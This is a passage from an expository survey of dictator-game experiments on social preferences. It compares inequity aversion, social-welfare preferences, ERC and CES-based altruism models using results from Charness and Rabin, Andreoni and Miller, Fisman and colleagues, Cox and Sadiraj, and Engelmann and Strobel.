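Charness and Rabin compare this choice with the one between (200, 700) and (600, 600), where a sacrifice of 100 also gives the recipient 400 more. In that game 73 percent of dictators made the sacrifice, compared with 33 percent in this one. The two games were played in different cities, which may explain part of the difference, although the results in the two cities were almost identical in the game with (750, 375). People seem much less willing to help when helping puts them behind. That fits social-welfare preferences with σ well below ρ, but it also fits many people disliking being behind.

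### Counting consistent choices

The seven games produced 232 choices. Charness and Rabin counted how many of them each theory could explain with some permitted value of ρ and σ. Social-welfare preferences explained 97 percent, far more than any other theory. But a theory can score well on this count simply by allowing almost any choice, so the following table also shows the number of games in which each theory rules out one of the options, how often its predictions were correct in those games, and the number of consistent choices to expect if every dictator had tossed a coin.

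| Theory | Consistent choices | Games with an excluded option | Right in those games | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 158 (68%) | 6 | 132 of 206 (64%) | 129 (56%) |
| Competitive | 140 (60%) | 6 | 104 of 196 (53%) | 134 (58%) |
| Inequity aversion | 175 (75%) | 3 | 49 of 106 (46%) | 179 (77%) |
| Social-welfare | 224 (97%) | 2 | 54 of 62 (87%) | 201 (87%) |

Social-welfare preferences rule out only two of the fourteen options: refusing to give the other player money when it costs nothing, and destroying all the money. They are consistent with 97 percent of choices, but they would be consistent with 87 percent if subjects had tossed coins, so most of that fit comes from how little they forbid. Self-interest fits 29 more choices than it would if subjects had tossed coins, and social-welfare preferences fit 23 more.

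One of the two games is the choice between (800, 200) and (0, 0), where self-interest makes the same correct prediction. So in only one dictator game do social-welfare preferences make a prediction that self-interest doesn't. That game is the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400), where the dictator gets 400 either way. As social-welfare preferences predict, 18 of the 26 dictators chose (750, 400). If they had all tossed coins, at least 18 would have chosen it about 4% of the time.

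Inequity aversion has a bigger problem, because it did slightly worse than coin tosses. It makes firm predictions in three games, each time that dictators will choose (400, 400), but a majority did so in only one. The count of consistent choices is also generous to inequity aversion. Charness and Rabin counted the choice of (700, 500) as consistent because their parameter range is wider than Fehr and Schmidt's and allows values such as ρ = 0.5 and σ = −0.1. They note in the 2000 version of the paper that applying Fehr and Schmidt's limits would reduce the 175 consistent choices to 163, or 70 percent.

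Half the dictators chose (750, 375), which social-welfare preferences allow and their main rival rules out. This is some evidence for social-welfare preferences, but the theory rules out few choices and did not predict that half would choose this option. Social-welfare preferences would have been equally consistent with every dictator choosing it, or none.

The full set of two-person games, including those with a first mover, gives a fairer test. Charness and Rabin looked at players in these games who decided last and could lose money by their choice. When a sacrifice fitted social-welfare preferences but not inequity aversion, players made it 35 percent of the time (92 of 266), compared with 8 percent (9 of 120) when it fitted inequity aversion but not social-welfare preferences. Charness and Rabin caution that the second kind of sacrifice cost more on average, so the true difference in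 motives is presumably smaller than the gap between these rates.

### More people who could give for free

Only 26 dictators faced the costless choice that best separates the theories. Charness and Grosskopf (2000) tested similar choices with more people in *Relative Payoffs and Happiness*. They gave students in Barcelona several dictator games in which the dictator's own payoff hardly changed, to see whether unhappy people care more about how their payoffs compare with others'. They found no general link with happiness, although people who pushed the recipient's payoff below their own tended to be slightly less happy.

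Of 61 dictators, 66 percent chose (900, 600) over (600, 600), close to the 69 percent in Berkeley. The same dictators also chose between (400, 600) and (600, 600), where the unequal option lowers the recipient's payoff without raising the dictator's. Seven of them (11 percent) chose it. That choice is competitive, so about a third of the 34 percent who declined to raise the recipient's payoff may have been competitive.

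In a second study, Charness and Grosskopf let 108 students pick any payoff for the recipient from 300 to 1200, while their own stayed at 600. The maximum was by far the most popular choice:

| Payoff chosen for the recipient | Students |
|---|---|
| Less than 600 | 9 (8%) |
| 600 | 11 (10%) |
| Between 600 and 1200 | 8 (7%) |
| 1200 | 80 (74%) |

From these results and their own, Charness and Rabin guess that when giving is free, about 70 percent of choices come from social-welfare preferences, 20 percent from inequity aversion and 10 percent from competitiveness.

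Charness and Grosskopf also offered choices in which students had to give up 25 pesetas, about 17 cents, to raise or lower the recipient's payoff. Two-thirds chose (1200, 600) over (625, 625), letting the recipient get far ahead. Only 12 percent chose (600, 600) over (1200, 625) to prevent that. In the model, the first choice requires a σ above 1/24 and the second a σ below −1/23. Roughly a fifth of people must therefore lie in the narrow band around zero, where they favor one outcome or the other only if it costs them nothing. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's population, in which 70 percent of people have a σ of −0.5 or lower.

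These students also behaved fairly consistently. Across the three decisions, 62 of the 108 always chose the largest total, and another 17 did so except where it cost them money. Five always chose equal payoffs.

### Estimates of the weights

To make firmer predictions than "anything in this range," Charness and Rabin estimated one ρ and one σ for everybody. They assumed that people share the same preferences but make errors, and that large errors are rarer than small ones. If two options give utilities u₁ and u₂, the probability of choosing the first is

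e^(γu₁) / (e^(γu₁) + e^(γu₂)),

where γ measures precision. At γ = 0 people choose at random, and as γ grows they pick the better option ever more reliably. The researchers fitted this formula to all 903 choices by dictators and second movers in the two-person games.

The best fit had ρ = 0.423, σ = −0.014 and γ = 0.014. Adding ρ to a purely selfish model greatly improved the fit, raising the log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) from −593.4 to −527.9. Adding σ as well raised it only to −527.7, which was not a significant improvement, because the estimate of σ is so close to zero. Charness and Rabin accept that in these regressions neither social-welfare preferences nor inequity aversion fits significantly better than what they call charity, which is caring about people who have less and ignoring people who have more.

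This result is awkward for a paper that emphasizes efficiency. In the formula with λ and δ, a σ of zero means δ = 1, so the average person would put 42 percent of the weight on the minimum payoff, 58 percent on their own payoff and none on the total. Yet half the dictators chose (750, 375) over (400, 400), which lowers both the minimum and the dictator's own payoff. Of the four motives, only concern for efficiency can explain their choice. It disappears from the estimates because other people, and the same people after a selfish first move, pulled the average down.

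The estimates are also mediocre at predicting choices in the dictator games. In the choice between (700, 500) and (300, 600), the first option has a utility of 500 + 200 × (−0.014) = 497.2, and the second has 600 − 300 × 0.423 = 473.1. Multiplying the difference of 24.1 by γ gives about 0.34, which corresponds to a 58 percent probability of choosing the first option. In fact, 33 percent of dictators chose it, so the estimates predict the wrong majority.

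Doing the same for the other games, and working out what Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would do, gives the following:

| Choice | Actual share | Predicted by the estimates | Predicted by Fehr and Schmidt's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| (750, 400) over (400, 400) | 69% | 48% | At most 30% |
| (750, 375) over (400, 400) | 49% | 40% | 0% |
| (800, 200) over (0, 0) | 100% | 94% | 30% |
| (700, 500) over (300, 600) | 33% | 58% | 0% |
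| (600, 600) over (200, 700) | 73% | 83% | 70% |
| (400, 400) over (0, 800) | 22% | 30% | 40% |

Predictions from Charness and Rabin's estimates are off by 13 percentage points on average, and those from Fehr and Schmidt's population by about 35. The comparison somewhat favors Charness and Rabin, since these choices were among the data behind their estimates. Adjusting the weights doesn't help much. A higher σ would bring the prediction for (750, 400) closer to the data, but it would also raise the prediction for (700, 500), which is already far too high.

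The games in which the dictator starts out ahead also give different estimates of ρ. If σ is zero and γ stays at 0.014, ρ must be about 0.34 to match the 73 percent who chose (600, 600), about 0.39 to match the 22 percent who chose (400, 400), and only about 0.17 to match the 33 percent who chose (700, 500). Choosing (700, 500) puts the dictator behind, but σ is supposed to account for that already, so being behind cannot explain why an average dictator with fixed weights would be so much less generous in that game.

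Dictators differ, and a model that allows for this can fit the results better. If everyone's σ lies between zero and ρ, anyone with a ρ below 0.2 would refuse (700, 500) and anyone with a ρ above 0.5 would choose it. For 33 percent of dictators overall to choose it, about four-fifths of the people in between would have to refuse, so their ρ would have to be bunched not far above 0.2. That's possible, but we can't confirm it from the seven games, because no dictator played all of them.

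### Selfish first movers, and the authors' doubts

When the other player moved first, his choice affected how the second player treated him. In one game he could take (550, 550) or let her choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375). Passing up the equal split meant he hoped to gain 200 at her expense. Only 7 percent of second movers in Barcelona then gave him the 750, compared with 48 percent in the dictator game. In Berkeley the share fell from 50 to 18 percent. Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal, since people stopped helping much more often than they paid to punish. Kindness had no matching effect. When first movers gave up 725, 750 or 800 that they could have taken, leaving the other player with nothing, only 38 or 39 percent of second movers gave them the 750. An exception was the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400), where the gift cost the second mover nothing. Just 6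 percent refused it after a kind move, compared with 31 percent of dictators. Misbehavior is estimated to lower the weight on the other player's payoff by about 0.11, and this effect matters much more to the fit than σ does.

Charness and Rabin do not claim to have disproved inequity aversion. Their participants punished less than people do in most other experiments, so extrapolating from their results is risky. They also point out that Fehr and Schmidt's model needs only about 40 percent of people to be inequity-averse, which is arguably compatible with the new data. Charness and Rabin's own model cannot explain why responders reject ultimatum offers unless it includes reciprocity. Its fitted weights, like all earlier estimates, depend on the games chosen.

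Charness and Rabin had some contrary evidence of their own. In a survey with imaginary money, described in the 2000 version, 62 percent of students in Barcelona said they would choose (400, 400) over (2000, 400), twice the proportion of Berkeley dictators who refused to give the recipient an extra 350 at no cost to themselves. People might choose differently with real money. But if the survey answers are sincere, they count against any model with a fixed σ, in which the size of the gap cannot affect a choice that costs the dictator nothing. A person with a positive σ would give the recipient 2000 as readily as 750, and a person with a negative σ would refuse both. Charness and Rabin suspected that inequity aversion might matter more when the gap is large.

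Another 28 percent of the students said they would even give up 25 pesetas to have (375, 375) instead of (2000, 400). When Charness and Grosskopf used real money and a payoff gap of 575, only 12 percent of their students gave up that amount for equal payoffs.

Charness and Rabin also could not check whether one person's choices fit a single ρ and σ. They note that each participant made at most eight decisions, some as a first mover, which was little more than the number of parameters they would have had to estimate for each person.

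## Dictators who face different prices of giving (2002–2015)

Andreoni and Miller came closer to checking whether one set of preferences explains all of a person's choices. They asked each dictator to divide money many times and varied the cost of giving between decisions.

In Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, the dictator divides tokens, and a token can be worth more to one person than to the other. If a token is worth 1 point to her and 3 points to the recipient, she gives up a third of a point for each point the recipient gains, so the price of giving is one third. In an ordinary dictator game the price is 1. These are three of the budgets, with payoffs in points worth ten cents each:

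| Tokens | Value kept / passed | Price of giving | Pass nothing | Equal payoffs | Pass everything | Average share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 / 1 | 3 | (0, 120) | (30, 30) | (40, 0) | 20% |
| 60 | 1 / 1 | 1 | (0, 60) | (30, 30) | (60, 0) | 24% |
| 40 | 1 / 3 | 1/3 | (0, 40) | (30, 30) | (120, 0) | 32% |

At a price of 1, equal payoffs do not reduce the total. At a price of 3 or one third, they halve the largest possible total, from 120 to 60. At prices closer to 1, the reduction is smaller. With 60 tokens and a price of one half, for instance, a dictator can produce a total of 120 or give each person 40 points, for a total of 80. When the price of giving is above 1, a dictator who wants the largest total keeps everything, just as a selfish one does, so only budgets with a price below 1 distinguish the two.

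The dictators were 176 volunteers from intermediate and upper-level economics courses, who may not give like other people. Most made eight decisions and the last group made eleven, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random. On average, dictators passed 9 percent of their tokens when the price was 4 and 37 percent when it was one quarter. At a price of 1 they passed 23 percent, almost exactly what Forsythe's dictators gave. Eckel (2021) writes in *Giving according to GARP*, a review named after the paper, that giving responds to price and endowment much as consumers' purchases do.

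### A test for any stable preference

Andreoni and Miller tested gifts the way economists test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with one another. Suppose a dictator divides 60 tokens under each of two budgets. In budget X, a token is worth 2 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to the recipient if she passes it. In budget Y, a kept token is worth 1 point and a passed token 2. She passes 50 tokens in X, so she gets 20 points and the recipient gets 50. She passes 10 tokens in Y, so she gets 50 points and the recipient gets 20.

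In X she took (50, 20) when she could have had (20, 80). Since (20, 80) gives her 30 points more than (20, 50) and the recipient the same, she must prefer (50, 20) to (20, 50). In Y she took (20, 50) when she could have had (50, 35), which gives her 15 points more than (50, 20) and the recipient the same, so she must prefer (20, 50) to (50, 20). No stable preference allows both choices if she wants more for herself when the recipient's payoff stays the same.

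The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions across any number of budgets. If a person picks A when she could afford B, picks B when she could afford C, and so on down to Z, then she must not pick Z when she could have had A with money left over. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices obey this rule, some well-behaved utility function would produce all of them.

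Afriat also supplied a score for near misses. The dictator in the example could have afforded the payoffs she rejected with 45 of her 60 tokens in either budget, so the contradiction would disappear only if both budgets shrank to three-quarters of their size. Her score is 0.75, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1. (Economists call the score the critical cost efficiency index, but it has nothing to do with the total payoff.)

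Of the 176 dictators, 158 made no contradictory choices, and another 14 would have made none if they had changed a choice very slightly. Only three scored below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller conclude that 98 percent of people give as if they were maximising a stable utility function.

But eight decisions give dictators few chances to contradict themselves. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 dictators who picked at random, and 22 percent passed the test with eight budgets, but 5 percent with eleven. Passing is also not evidence of any particular motive, since a selfish person would pass, and so would anyone who fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

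### Selfish dictators, equalizers and maximizers

The choices themselves say more about motives. Andreoni and Miller found three groups whose members followed a simple rule exactly, and assigned everyone else to the rule that came closest:

| Rule | Followed exactly | Closest to it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40 | 43 | 83 (47%) |
| Make payoffs equal | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 (30%) |
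| Maximize the total | 11 | 28.5 | 39.5 (22%) |

(The halves belong to one person who was equally close to two rules.)

The 25 exact equalizers fit both inequity aversion and maximin, as Engelmann and Strobel point out in their survey. Changing the price does not separate those motives, because the minimum payoff on each of these budgets is highest where the payoffs are equal.

The equalizers don't fit the values of β that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, though. In their formula, a dictator who is ahead passes a token only if β exceeds p/(1 + p), where p is the price of giving. This threshold is 0.5 at a price of 1 and 0.75 at a price of 3, which every dictator faced. Nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population has a β above 0.6, so none of them would equalize at every price, but 14 percent of Andreoni and Miller's dictators did.

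The 11 exact maximizers are a problem for inequity aversion itself, because they gave away all their tokens whenever a token was worth more to the recipient than to them. This left them with nothing and the recipient with up to 160 points.

### The curvature of a dictator's preferences

To describe dictators who follow no simple rule, Andreoni and Miller used a utility function with constant elasticity of substitution, a standard tool for studying demand. If the dictator gets x and the recipient gets y, her utility is

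U = [a·xᶜ + (1 − a)·yᶜ]^(1/c).

Here a is the weight she puts on herself, and c, which is at most 1, sets the curvature of her preferences. (Andreoni and Miller call the curvature ρ, which is unrelated to Charness and Rabin's ρ.) At c = 1, only the weighted sum of the payoffs matters to her. As c falls, she minds more if either person has very little, and when c is extremely negative, only the lower payoff matters to her.

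Maximising this function gives the share of her tokens that she passes at price p:

1 / (1 + A·p^(c/(1 − c))), where A = (a/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − c)).

Suppose a dictator puts equal weight on both people, so that a = 0.5 and A = 1, and has 40 tokens. The curvature alone then decides how she responds to the price:

| Curvature | Tokens passed at price 3 | At price 1 | At price 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0 | Any number | 40 |
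| c = 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| c close to 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| c = −1 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| c extremely negative | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If c is above zero, the dictator shifts tokens toward whoever gets more points per token, so she passes more when giving gets cheaper. With c = 0.5 and a price of one third, the recipient gets 90 points and she gets 10, even though she cares about both equally. If c is below zero, she passes fewer tokens when giving gets cheaper, because each one is worth more to the recipient. He still ends up better off, and with c = −1 he gets about 25 points at a price of 3 and about 44 at a price of one third.

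So the formula separates two questions that a fixed sum of money mixes together: how much a person favors herself, and whether she would sacrifice equality for a larger total. Andreoni and Miller estimated a and c for the dictators who followed no rule exactly, pooling everyone in a group. Putting their estimates into the formula gives these shares of tokens passed:

| Group | a | c | Price 3 | Price 1 | Price 1/3 |
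|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| Nearly equalizing | 0.65 | −0.35 | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| Nearly maximizing | 0.58 | 0.67 | 4% | 28% | 78% |

In an ordinary dictator game, the nearly equalizing group gives only slightly more than the nearly maximizing group. When the price of giving falls to one third, the nearly maximizing group gives more than twice as much.

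### Fifty budgets for each person

Eight decisions were too few to estimate a and c for each dictator separately. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, used a graphical program to collect 50 decisions from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates. For each decision, the program drew a randomly chosen budget line, with the dictator's tokens on one axis and the recipient's on the other, and the dictator clicked on the point she wanted.

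Contradictions were much more common. Only eight people had none, and they always kept everything. But 54 people (71 percent) scored above 0.90 on Afriat's scale. Of 25,000 simulated dictators who chose at random, only 12 scored that high, and the average across all of them was 0.60. Most real dictators were therefore far more consistent than chance. When the researchers gave the simulated dictators only eight budgets, their average score rose to 0.91, so a high score in an experiment as short as Andreoni and Miller's is fairly weak evidence of a stable preference.

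Simple rules were also rarer. Twenty people kept everything, two always maximized the total and two made the payoffs nearly equal. With more budgets, people presumably had more chances to depart from a rule.

Fisman and colleagues estimated a and c individually for 45 people, after leaving out the selfish and the very inconsistent. The estimate of c was clearly above zero for 24 people and clearly below zero for 16. For the other five it was close to zero, meaning that the price hardly affected how they divided their tokens. The researchers describe a "significant majority" as more concerned with the total than with equality, but 24 out of 45 is only just over half. The variation between people is more striking. Some would give nearly everything away when giving was cheap, some did the opposite, and no single c comes close to describing them all.

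Engelmann and Strobel raise a problem with both experiments. Every dictator was also someone else's recipient, as in Charness and Rabin's sessions. A dictator who dislikes inequality but expects to receive nothing from the other dictator may keep everything to avoid ending up behind. Some dictators who look selfish may have reasoned this way.

The estimates also depend on how the researcher treats mistakes. Breitmoser (2013), in *Estimation of social preferences in generalized dictator games*, reanalysed two large sets of such choices and found that regression models fitted the noise in the data. The paper identified types of people more reliably with models that treat mistakes as Charness and Rabin's model does.

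### Law students and other Americans

In 2015 Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, together with Pamela Jakiela, published a comparison of 208 Yale Law School students with 309 Americans aged 40 and under from a national survey panel. They chose Yale because its graduates often go on to powerful positions. Both groups divided money at varying prices of giving.

According to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015), a summary from Harvard Law School, almost 80 percent of the law students were efficiency-focused, compared with just under half of the general sample. Efficiency-focused here means that they spent less on the recipient when giving became more expensive. The law students were also more often selfish, and less often put equal weight on themselves and the recipient. Yet self-described Democrats outnumbered self-described Republicans among them by more than ten to one.

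Efficiency-focused students outnumbered equality-focused ones at Berkeley too. Boston University's account of the study puts the ratio at about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates, compared with four to one among the Yale law students. In the Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, Markovits called the pattern "an eliteness effect." The study doesn't show whether elite institutions select such people or shape them. Any value of c also fits a person who keeps everything at every price, so the larger number of selfish people at Yale makes the 80 percent figure a little less certain than it looks.

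The law students who favored efficiency in the laboratory more often took private-sector jobs after graduation, and those who favored equality more often joined nonprofits.

Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, used the same method with 1,002 American adults of all ages. About 31 percent put equal weight on themselves and the recipient, 16 percent were selfish, and the rest were in between. In this sample, 58 percent were equality-focused. Again, few people followed an exact rule: 85 always equalized, 81 kept nearly everything, and only two always maximized the total.

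People who favored equality were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, even among people with similar demographic characteristics. The weight people put on themselves did not predict their vote. Younger and poorer Americans favored efficiency more than others did, so high income alone cannot explain why elites favor it. Demographic characteristics together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in a and c.

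### Choices that make somebody poorer for nothing

The formula with a and c assumes that a dictator never wants the recipient to have less. Andreoni and Miller tested this with 34 of their students. They fixed how many tokens each person had and let the student decide what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens facing a recipient with 130 could set the value at 10 cents, which gave her $1 and the recipient $13, or choose a lower value and reduce both payoffs.

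Most students left the value at 10 cents, but eight lowered it when they were behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the student with 10 tokens gets a utility of 10 − 120α for each cent of value, so she should choose zero if α is above one twelfth. That would apply to 70 percent of people in the population they assumed, but only one student ever chose zero. Engelmann and Strobel note that the choices do not fit ERC either, since lowering the value costs a student money without changing her share of the total.

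Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, looked for such choices on a larger scale. A Pareto-damaging choice lowers someone's payoff and raises nobody's. Their computer drew a set of payoffs shaped like a staircase with two corners, such as (20, 80) and (70, 30), with the recipient's payoff first. The dictator could pick one of the corners, or any point that paid neither person more than that corner did. A dictator who wants 80 for herself can give the recipient up to 20 without reducing her own payoff. To give him more than 20, she has to drop to 30.

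Each of 58 people made 50 such choices. After the researchers dropped five participants who often threw away money for both people, 29 percent of the remaining choices were Pareto-damaging. Nearly three-quarters of these hurt the recipient. Engelmann and Strobel report that 83 percent of the choices that hurt the recipient also increased inequality, and slightly more than half of that group left him nothing.

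Neither inequity aversion nor social-welfare preferences can explain a dictator who takes 80 and leaves nothing when she could have taken 80 and left 20. Spite could explain it, but so could indifference, because the pointer started at zero for both people each round and a selfish dictator had no reason to move it in the recipient's direction. Only three of the 53 people were consistently competitive. Of those the researchers could classify, 60 percent took the most they could and then gave the recipient as much as possible without taking less themselves.

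The choices that hurt only the dictator all reduced inequality. They made up 7 or 8 percent of all choices, although Fehr and Schmidt had dismissed this behavior as implausible.

### Altruism centered on oneself

Cox and Sadiraj also used their experiment, in which dictators gave money to recipients who ended up with more than the dictators, as evidence against Charness and Rabin's model. If the model's weights are fixed, a dictator who starts with as much as the recipient and whose gift is tripled should send everything if σ is above one quarter and nothing if it is below. Only four of the 30 dictators sent all $10, and 15 sent part of it. A linear model can't explain these partial gifts, for the same reason that Fehr and Schmidt's formula couldn't explain gifts of $3 out of $10.

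That failure might call only for a curve in place of the lines, so Cox and Sadiraj designed two further games to test efficiency and maximin directly. Each group had four people, and the dictator received $15 whatever she chose:

| Game | Others' payoffs | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (33 dictators) | $5, $7, $38 | $65 | 15% |
| | $5, $20, $20 | $60 | 70% |
| | $5, $11, $11 | $42 | 15% |
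| Maximin (32 dictators) | $9, $10, $26 | $60 | 6% |
| | $8, $17, $20 | $60 | 88% |
| | $5, $20, $20 | $60 | 6% |

In the efficiency game the lowest payoff is always $5, so a dictator with social-welfare preferences should pick the largest total, but 85 percent did not. In the maximin game the total is always $60, so she should pick the highest minimum, but 94 percent did not. Neither choice would have reduced the dictators' own payoffs.

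Cox and Sadiraj go too far in treating this as evidence against preferences for efficiency and maximin. Most dictators in the efficiency game chose a total of $60 over one of $42, and most in the maximin game raised the lowest payoff from $5 to $8. But they refused to take $13 from one person so that a much richer one could gain $18, or to take $7 from the second-poorest person so that the poorest could gain $1. These refusals contradict the assumption that people care only about the minimum and the total, regardless of how the rest is distributed. Charness and Rabin had suggested that a better model might need the full distribution of payoffs.

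Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the popular choice in the maximin game. In the efficiency game it predicts the $42 total, which 15 percent of dictators chose. Cox and Sadiraj say that ERC does equally badly in the efficiency game, but they assumed that its ideal share is one half. Bolton and Ockenfels set it at 1/n, which is a quarter in a group of four, so ERC predicts the most popular choice, which gave the dictator $15 of $60. In the maximin game the dictator's share is a quarter in all three options, and ERC cannot explain why 88 percent of dictators picked the same one.

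Cox and Sadiraj's alternative, which they call egocentric altruism, is close to Andreoni and Miller's formula. The dictator gets x, the others get y₁, y₂ and so on, and her utility is

U = (1/c) · (xᶜ + θ · Σ yⱼᶜ),

where θ, the weight on each other person, is at least 0 and below 1. She is always glad when someone gains, but less so the more that person already has. And if two people are to have unequal payoffs, she would rather have the larger one herself. An earlier version, Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, had separate weights for people richer and poorer than the dictator, as Charness and Rabin do.

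With c = 0.5, a dictator adds up the square roots of the others' payoffs. In the order of the table, the totals for the three options are 11.0, 11.2 and 8.9 in the efficiency game and 11.3, 11.4 and 11.2 in the maximin game. She therefore picks the second option in both games, which was also the popular choice. If θ is also 0.5, she would send $4 in the game with tripled gifts, where dictators sent $3.60 on average.

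The model is consistent with every choice in the tripling game, 85 percent in the efficiency game and 88 percent in the maximin game. The first two figures are weaker evidence for the model than the third. The model allows any gift in the tripling game, and it excludes only the $42 option in the efficiency game, so random choices there would have fitted it two-thirds of the time. In the maximin game it predicts one option out of three, but Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same one. Cox and Sadiraj also built the model after seeing these results, so it still had to be tested on choices they had not seen.

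## Efficiency against equality when three people are paid (2004–2006)

Cox and Sadiraj could test efficiency against maximin because each of their dictators decided for several people at once. The two motives never conflict when there is one recipient and the dictator's own payoff is fixed. Every dollar she adds to the recipient's payoff raises the total. If he is poorer than she is, it also raises the minimum and narrows the gap, so efficiency, maximin and inequity aversion all favor giving it. If he is richer, the minimum is her own payoff, which she can't change.

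With a second recipient, the dictator can help one person at another's expense. The experimenter can make the poorest person's gain small and the richest person's loss large, so that the dictator has to choose between raising the lowest payoff and keeping the total high. Three-person games can also distinguish ERC, in which people care about their share of the total, from Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which they compare their payoff with each other person's.

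Fixing the dictator's own payoff also helps, because even a weak preference should decide her choice if she earns the same whatever she does.

### One choice per student

Engelmann and Strobel used both ideas in most of the 13 versions of the game that they ran between 1998 and 2001. Their 586 participants took part at the end of lectures in the first weeks of introductory economics courses at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student received a sheet listing three ways to pay three people and chose one. The sheet also gave the total for each option, so that choices would not depend on students' arithmetic. Afterwards the experimenters randomly assigned students to groups of three and to roles, then carried out each dictator's choice. Students collected their money in sealed envelopes the following week. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 21 German marks, with a mark worth about 50 cents.

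Engelmann and Strobel asked everyone to choose before the roles were known, which gave them three choices from each group instead of one. The drawback of this design, which economists call role uncertainty, is that a student who might have ended up as the poor person may have thought harder about that person's position, even though her choice would count only if she became the dictator. The design became one of the points of dispute.

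Each student made only one choice, so the results describe groups of people and can't show whether any one person was consistent.

### Taxing the rich

In the taxation games, the dictator is a middle earner who decides how much money to move from a rich person to a poor one. A heavier tax raises the total payoff in game F and lowers it in game E. Each game had 68 dictators.

| Game | Rich person | Dictator | Poor person | Total | Theories and motives that favor it | Chosen by |
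|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 18.4 | Efficiency, maximin, Fehr and Schmidt | 84% |
| | 8.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 | None | 10% |
| | 9.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 17.6 | ERC | 6% |
| E | 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 18.4 | Efficiency, ERC | 40% |
| | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 18.0 | None | 24% |
| | 7.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 17.6 | Maximin, Fehr and Schmidt | 37% |

ERC favors the lightest tax in both games, and maximin and Fehr and Schmidt's model favor the heaviest. The heaviest tax gives the largest total in F and the lightest does in E, so the difference in choices between the games shows how much efficiency matters. In F, 83.8 percent of students chose the heaviest tax. In E, only 37 percent did, and 39.7 percent chose the lightest, although it left the poor person with the least.

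The results were almost the same with larger payoffs. In one of these games, described earlier, a heavy tax took 8 marks from the rich person and gave the poor person 2. Of 30 students, 43 percent chose that tax, 40 percent chose no tax and 17 percent chose the moderate one. In the matching game, where a heavy tax raised the total, 87 percent chose it.

ERC predicts choices poorly. Only 6 of 98 students chose the option it predicts when efficiency did not also favor that option. Fehr and Schmidt's model does better. Of the 33 students who mentioned fairness in a questionnaire about their choices, 32 had picked the option it predicts. But that option was also the maximin option in all four games. Engelmann and Strobel show that the two coincide because of how such tax choices are structured, so we can't tell from the taxation games whether students wanted to narrow the gaps or to help the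 poorest person.

Social-welfare preferences fit 160 of the 196 choices in the four games (82 percent) if students may differ in how much they care about the lowest payoff and the total payoff. Random choices would have fit half the time, so this result is more impressive than the 97 percent the same theory fit in Charness and Rabin's own dictator games.

### Making everyone else poorer

In the game that Engelmann and Strobel call N, the dictator is again in the middle, but she can only reduce the inequality by making both of the others poorer:

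| Rich person | Dictator | Poor person | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 5 | 29 | 70% |
| 13 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 27% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 3% |

Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the last option. That option puts the dictator 2 marks behind the rich person and 7 ahead of the poor one, which gives her a utility of 8 − α − 3.5β. The first option puts her 8 behind and 3 ahead, for a utility of 8 − 4α − 1.5β. The last option is better by 3α − 2β, which is positive for anyone who dislikes inequality and minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. Such a person would take 4 marks from the poor person to take 6 from the rich one. Engelmann and Strobel named this group of games "envy games" after that motive. ERC predicts the middle option, where the dictator has exactly a third of the total.

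Of 30 students, 21 chose the first option, which is best for everyone else and costs the dictator nothing. Only one made the choice that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts. The remaining eight may have cared about their share of the total, but Engelmann and Strobel think some could have made mistakes, as people often do when they face the same choice between lotteries twice.

People might choose carelessly when their own money is not at stake, so another version gave the dictator 7 marks for the first option, 8 for the second and 9 for the third. The third option now paid her the most and had the smallest gaps between payoffs, so Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that everyone will choose it, even selfish people. But 23 of 30 students chose the first option and gave up 2 marks. When the sacrifice was only 1 mark, 18 of 30 chose it. One would expect fewer people to make the larger sacrifice,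 and Engelmann and Strobel attribute the reversal to chance. The stakes were also small, since two marks were worth about a dollar and each student had only a one-in-three chance of becoming the dictator.

Fehr and Schmidt have since argued that inequity aversion can account for the envy games if people can mind being ahead more than being behind, and if their dislike of a gap need not be proportional to its size. In the version where the first option costs 2 marks, the first of these assumptions alone explains little. A dictator who follows the linear formula prefers the first option to the third only if β is greater than 2/3 + 4α/3. That would require 77 percent of students to have a β above two-thirds, but the highest β in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population is 0.6.

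### When the dictator is the richest or the poorest

The dictator is the richest person in the group in game R and the poorest in game P. ERC and the Fehr–Schmidt model make the same predictions in these games, so the same result can contradict both theories.

| Game | Richer recipient | Dictator | Poorer recipient | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 11 | 12 | 2 | 25 | 27% |
| | 8 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 20% |
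| | 5 | 12 | 4 | 21 | 53% |
| P | 14 | 4 | 5 | 23 | 60% |
| | 11 | 4 | 6 | 21 | 7% |
| | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 33% |

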